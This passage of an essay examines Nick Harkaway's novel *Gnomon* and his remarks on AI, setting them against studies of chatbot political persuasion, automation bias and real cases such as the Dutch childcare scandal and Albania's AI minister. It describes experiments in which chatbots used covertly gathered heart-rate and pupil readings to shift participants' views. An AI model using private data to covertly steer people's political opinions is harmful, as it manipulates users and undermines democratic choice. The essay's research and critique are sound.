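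The Witness would have far more than nine facts to work with. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to it in *Sensed but Not Told*, using a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each of 24 participants argued with a chatbot four times. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received these readings, at first without the participant's knowledge. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without. However, whenever the chatbot had the readings, it also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, which may explain some of the difference. With so few people, the result is only a hint that Harkaway's premise may look stronger when the data is more intimate.

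Personal information about someone may take time to have an effect. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships with friends and partners on five consecutive days. Repeated contact contributed more to their sense of closeness to the chatbot than the personal information it had about them. But the conversations weren't about politics, and five days is much shorter than a lifetime under the Witness.

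All these experiments leave out an important use of data, deciding whom to approach. Researchers assign people to a chatbot at random, whereas campaigns look for people they can persuade or would prefer not to vote. Channel 4 News reported in 2020 that a database from Trump's 2016 campaign categorized 3.5 million Black Americans as "Deterrence", a report the campaign dismissed. Campaigns also have to get people to listen, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through a long political argument with a machine outside a study.

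### Democracy without rational voters

Political scientists criticized the third premise well before Harkaway brought up brain science. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels reject the "folk theory" of democracy, which says that voters have views about policy and choose leaders who will carry them out. They argue that most people know little about policy and take many of their opinions from the party they already support. They also argue that when voters judge a government by results, they punish it for things it couldn't have prevented. Achen and Bartels estimate that 2.8 million Americans voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet.

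Their most famous example, the claim that shark attacks lost Woodrow Wilson votes along the New Jersey shore in 1916, is weaker. In 2018, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the case along with a century of other shark attacks and found little evidence that such attacks affect elections. But the book's argument doesn't depend on this example, and even half of that argument would make the third premise doubtful as a description of voters.

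It may also be wrong about what democracy depends on. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that we should ask how to get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, rather than who should rule. Voters don't have to be wise for that, as long as they can vote a government out and it leaves. Adam Przeworski extended the idea in 1999, arguing that even if a coin toss chose the government, the losers might prefer waiting for the next toss to starting a civil war.

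The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends democracy on grounds of equality. People disagree about how to live together and tend to favour arrangements that suit people like themselves. Christiano argues that a society can publicly treat their interests as equally important by giving everyone an equal say. Citizens are entitled to that treatment even if they vote unwisely, just as defendants are entitled to a fair trial even if they aren't clever.

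Either defence would resolve Harkaway's 2019 difficulty. Either would also give him a better argument than his 2017 one, because both defences fail if voters are manipulated on a large scale. A government that can steer opinion may never have to leave office, and equal votes mean little if one company can sway millions of voters. He could drop the claim about rationality and still conclude that a powerful enough means of persuasion threatens democracy, whether or not it uses personal data.

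The effect doesn't have to be large, either. Suppose that ten of a hundred voters are well informed and prefer the better candidate by six to four, while the other ninety guess and split evenly. The guesses cancel out, so the ignorance of the ninety does no harm and the better candidate wins by 51 to 49. But if somebody persuades two of the ninety to switch to the worse candidate, the guesses no longer cancel out, and the worse candidate wins by the same margin.

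Markets can also work with less reasoning from traders than Harkaway assumes. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran a simulated market in which computer traders made random bids and offers, limited only by a rule against trading at a loss. The traders still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. But Gode and Sunder had fixed in advance what each item was worth to each trader. If a seller can change what people want, an efficient market will supply more of what the seller has led them to want.

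### Trump, Brexit and the self

Achen and Bartels think most people vote out of loyalty to a group. Harkaway came to a similar view of the two votes that had made *Gnomon* a warning again, but he thought the loyalty was a sign that social ties had broken down. He told Peper that as the old ties of family, place, religion and trade weaken, people make "lunging, desperate identifications with single points" such as Trump or Brexit.

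He called these choices "ontologies to protect the self". An ontology is an account of what exists. He seems to have meant that such a vote gives people a sense of who they are and what sort of world they live in, so they hardly care whether the policy would work.

Harkaway's references are a little muddled. He named Anthony Giddens and Bruno Latour, but the terms he linked to the theory come from other thinkers. "Liquid modernity" is Zygmunt Bauman's term, and "Dialectic of Enlightenment" is the title of a book by Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer. Giddens fits well enough, because he argued in *Modernity and Self-Identity* (1991) that people who can't inherit an identity have to keep making one. Latour is an odd choice, because he wrote a book called *We Have Never Been Modern*. Adorno and Horkheimer would have been more useful to Harkaway in the argument about data, since they believed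 that reason, which was meant to free people from fear, had become a technique for dominating them.

If Harkaway is right that a vote for Trump protects the self, argument should do little to change it. A study in *Nature* partly tests this. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved people by about ten points. Trump's supporters were harder to persuade, as Harkaway's theory would predict, but argument still had some effect on them.

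A vote can defend an identity and also be a political decision, and the theory is wrong to treat the two as alternatives. When Lord Ashcroft polled voters on the day of the Brexit referendum, 49 per cent of those who chose Leave said their main reason was the principle that decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK. That reason plainly expresses their identity, but it is also a view about who should make the law, which is a thoroughly political question. People didn't have to lose their old ties to vote in this way. A miner in 1950 who voted Labour because his father, his union and his whole village did was also standing by an identity, and it would be strange to say he hadn't made a political decision.

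## Whether machines could govern fairly, and the risk of handing them our judgment

The Fire Judges in *Gnomon* would have agreed with Achen and Bartels about voters, and they had a machine that could make up for voters' failings. Whether such a machine could govern more fairly than people depends on whether it is impartial, who can alter it, and whether the people under it can still tell when it is wrong. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a school might use software that marks every exam by the same standard, but the head teacher might have a password that lets them change the grades. Or nobody has the password, but after ten years no teacher remembers how to mark an essay, so nobody can tell whether the grades are right.

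The novel deals with all of this, but its portrayal of the System is fiction and not necessarily Harkaway's own view. He has said less about AI himself, and in milder terms.

### What the System offers

The System encourages people to spend some time each week voting, but doesn't force them. It assigns them more or less at random to bodies of about two hundred, which decide anything from asylum requests to commercial disputes, according to a passage in The Frumious Consortium's *Gnomon by Nick Harkaway, Pt. 1* (2021). They vote anonymously, and nobody may influence anyone else who is forming an opinion. Ireland tried something a little like this when a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people and a chair debated abortion before the 2018 referendum. Voters then approved a change close to the one the assembly had recommended.

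Some reviewers found the System as attractive as its citizens do. In Michigan Public's *'Gnomon' Starts Simply*, Jason Sheehan admitted that after fifty-odd pages he thought it was brilliant, and that even the mind-reading seemed okay. Martin (2017) wrote in *A dense, angry fable* that whether this future was a utopia or a dystopia was at first a matter of opinion. Mond (2018), in *Ian Mond reviews Gnomon by Nick Harkaway*, was less impressed and called it a "garden-variety dystopia", though one in which democracy flourishes.

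The mind-reading seems okay because the novel presents it as a health service. The Witness carries out twenty or thirty full interrogations a month purely as a precaution, and the suspects tend to come out happier and more productive. Inspector Neith has occasionally wondered whether to ask for one herself.

Harkaway's narrator also explains that nobody can bribe the Witness to give tabloid journalists pictures of actresses in their baths. This is an advantage over a police officer, but a machine that lacks certain human vices could still apply a bad rule equally to everyone. During her interrogation, Diana Hunter lists the conditions that the machine will correct while it is inside her head, ending with "cognitive dissonance and maladjustment syndrome", which she says almost anyone can have. Somebody had to decide what counts as maladjusted, and the machine's lack of prejudice doesn't help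 a person who fits the definition.

### Who can steer it

A May 2026 blog review of Harkaway's novel points out that the machine decides who votes, counts the votes and carries out the result. The machine also words each problem slightly differently for each voter, to engage that person's self-interest and altruism. The System's defenders think this helps people understand what they are choosing. The tailored wording also lets anyone who controls the machine influence the result without altering the count.

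Rigging the draw could be enough to change the result. If 45 per cent of the public supports a measure, a fairly drawn body of two hundred would pass it about 7 per cent of the time. If somebody secretly replaces twenty opponents with twenty supporters, the chance rises to about 91 per cent, even though every voter is real, votes freely and has heard no lies.

In the novel, the back door is called Firespine. Neith first suspects that something is wrong when she chases a suspect through London and finds that the cameras look away wherever the suspect goes. She later learns that Hunter was a Fire Judge too, and had become disillusioned and left. The other Judges meant well towards the public, but they harmed people who might expose them. They had Hunter interrogated to recover her share of control over Firespine, and had already taken apart the personality of a woman who discovered the flaw,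 on the pretext of treating her epilepsy.

A blogger who reviewed the book in January 2018 argued that Harkaway's System fails for lack of checks and balances, and compared it unfavourably with the US Constitution, whose framers assumed that anyone in office could be corrupted. That is mostly right, but the System does have a nominal check, since inspectors like Neith review the serious cases. However, they rely on the machine for nearly all their evidence. The ending takes this dependence to an extreme when Neith, who was supposed to judge the machine, discovers that she is one of its products. She is a character the interrogators planted in Hunter's mind to break down Hunter's defences.

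Someone who lives outside the System might judge it better, but in the novel, keeping an independent view is itself grounds for suspicion. *Conceptual Mass* (Alexander, 2018), a review of the book, notes that the Witness became curious about Hunter because her house was disconnected.

The novel's plot is not evidence that a real system would go the same way, because Harkaway invented the Fire Judges and could have left them out. A defender of machine governance could reply that the novel condemns the back door, not the machine itself. I think the harder problem for that defender is that the citizens could not find out whether their machine had a back door.

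### A perfect, wise friend

Harkaway made his best-known remark about AI as an aside, while answering Peper's question about science fiction. He asked why people are trying to build AI. In his view, they want "a perfect, wise friend" to stop them from doing stupid things, rather than something to make coffee and walk the dog. He said they are trying to build the angels they were promised, "who never show up".

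Taken by itself, the remark describes a motive. Harkaway didn't say that people are wrong to want such a friend, or that they would lose anything by having one. But he did say "stop", which is stronger than "advise". A friend who takes your keys when you are drunk, instead of just telling you not to drive, makes the decision for you. To turn the remark into a warning about surrendering judgment, he would need to add that people will trust the friend before it has earned their trust, or that they will get worse at deciding for themselves. He would also have to ask who owns the friend. *Gnomon* dramatises these worries, so it's reasonable to read them into the remark, but he did not state them in the interview.

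It is also doubtful as a general account of why people build or use AI. Companies build it largely to make money and save labour. Chatterji and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), classified a large sample of messages and found that about half asked for information or advice, while only about 2 per cent concerned relationships or personal reflection. People want guidance, but mostly on subjects such as cooking and homework, where a friend needs knowledge more than wisdom.

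In the same interview he called scientific advances "societally plastic". He said high-precision optics could lead to satellite surveillance, weather science, endoscopy or microbiology, depending on a society's biases. Automation could likewise leave people with a basic income and something close to plenty, or in a "hypercapitalist wasteland" without social security.

He tempers this by adding that many things people could change without breaking any physical law are still intractable, because society as it stands won't push against the trend. He isn't nostalgic either, and told Peper that humans without tools are just "unvaccinated, cold, and wet". He seems to think that a governing machine could turn out well or badly, depending largely on the society that builds it, and that our present society may not choose well. His 2017 remark that novelists who ignored AI would be "staggeringly irresponsible"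 fits this view, since people can hardly push for a better outcome if nobody has helped them imagine it.

### The later novels

Although chatbots came into everyday use after these interviews, no change in Harkaway's opinion has surfaced in the printed publicity for his four later novels. In Literary Hub's *Nick Harkaway on Not Going All The Way Into The Shadows*, an interview about *Titanium Noir* (2023), he discussed corporate power instead. The book's super-rich take a drug that makes them young and enormous but can damage their memories. They also control the historical record, or can edit it, so nobody can say whether the richest of them invented the drug or bought the company that did. Harkaway was impatient with the assumption that longer life must have an inherent drawback, and he took much the same attitude to technology in 2019.

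Harkaway says less about machine judgment when discussing his other books. Fresh Air's *After John le Carre's death his son had daunting task*, a radio interview about *Karla's Choice* (2024), introduces a Smiley who regrets having agreed to sacrifice an agent and his lover for a mission. That story is about deferring to an institution and involves no machine. *Sleeper Beach* (2025) returns to the detective of *Titanium Noir*, but no remark on AI has turned up in connection with it. Writing for CrimeReads about *The Taper Man* (2026), Harkaway praised a Japanese crime novel in which a superior tells a detective to follow his professional intuition, but he drew no conclusion about computers. He may have said more on the podcasts.

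### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can claim much of the cost from the state, and the tax authority pays them in advance. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect past applications, to give each new application a risk score. Officials then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no explanation of why a family had scored high. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data-protection authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

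A parent who then couldn't prove they had paid a small part of the childcare bill might have to repay the whole year's benefit, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused the parent an ordinary repayment plan. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, many of them on low incomes or from migrant families. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

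Parents could object and go to court, but they did not know that a model had scored them, and some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. A persistent lawyer, several journalists and two members of parliament had to force the facts out. One of the members, Pieter Omtzigt, had earlier written the Council of Europe's report on mass surveillance.

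The model was biased, but many families would still have been ruined without it. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, and officials had chosen that agency themselves. People also came up with the repayment rule, and judges approved it.

Harkaway's idea of plasticity explains this better than his wise friend does. In 2013 the Dutch public was furious about Bulgarian gangs who had used false addresses to claim benefits. Politicians demanded a crackdown, so the authority used its records to look for cheats. With other priorities, it could have used them to find families claiming less than they were owed.

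### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised that government tenders would become completely free of corruption. The national information-society agency, AKSHI, had developed Diella with Microsoft. It had started in January that year as an assistant on the state's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents.

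Diella had much less legal power than its title implied. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human still answered for what it did. Rama said Diella would take over tender decisions step by step. Reuters noted at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight and had not addressed the risk of someone manipulating the system. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional, and its members protested when Diella addressed parliament in a video.

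At the end of 2025 Diella still had its title, but reports from those months describe an online assistant and a government publicity effort, and mention no contract that it had awarded. That December, a court put AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated them on suspicion of rigging tenders. The prosecutors had not proved the allegation, and it did not concern decisions by Diella. Still, the case shows why a minister that nobody can bribe may be of limited use. A dishonest firm can instead bribe the people who maintain the software or write the specification. If an official writes a specification that only the favoured firm's product meets, even a perfectly impartial scorer will give that firm the contract.

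### What officials do with a machine's advice

Governments usually answer such worries by keeping a human in charge of the final decision. The standard objection is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), a set of three Dutch experiments about whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, along with other information that might contradict it. Some were told an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

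In the first experiment, 605 people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result, but participants were more likely to act on a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from a person or a machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it means a biased official can accept the computer's advice when it suits them and ignore it otherwise.

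The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find the stereotype effect. It took place soon after the childcare scandal, which may have made officials more careful, or more aware of which answer looked respectable. Either way, the results don't support the simple claim that people stop using their own judgment as soon as they see a computer's advice. The results also come from invented cases on a screen, and an official with hundreds of files and a supervisor who counts them may behave differently.

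In a larger, less reassuring study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender, though their own prejudices still had some effect.

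### The case for the machine

That result points to the best argument for letting machines decide, which is that human decisions are often dreadful. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success with one immigration judge and an 88 per cent chance with another in the same court. A machine would at least give identical applications the same result.

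A machine might also decide better. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), used New York bail records to simulate replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's. They estimated that the algorithm could cut missed court appearances by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or jail about 42 per cent fewer people without increasing missed appearances. It could do this while reducing racial disparities. The estimated gap between the algorithm and the judges is large, though nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

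Programs are also easier to audit than judges. An auditor can rerun a program with any detail changed, such as the defendant's race, but nobody can make a judge forget a case and decide it again. Amsterdam did something like this with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. According to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, the city found that the model wrongly flagged too many migrants and men, and adjusted it. In a live trial, the adjusted version wrongly flagged too many Dutch nationals and women, so the city abandoned it. The audit worked well, and it showed that an impartial system is hard to build even for people who are trying.

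Harkaway's remarks barely address this argument. He never compared a machine with a bad judge, and his phrase "societally plastic" is compatible with a decent society building a good machine. His objection to mass data collection would apply to a machine that needed everybody's data, but a bail algorithm can work from a court file. The novel offers more of an answer, because a corrupt judge affects only the cases in one courtroom, while anyone who gets into the System can corrupt every case at once, and the results will look as consistent as before.

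An outside auditor could catch that if the government lets one in, as Amsterdam's did. But the auditor also needs something to compare the machine with. Researchers discovered the asylum lottery in Miami because the judges disagreed with one another. If a single program had decided every case and refused nearly all the Colombians, the figures would have included no second judge's decisions to raise suspicion.
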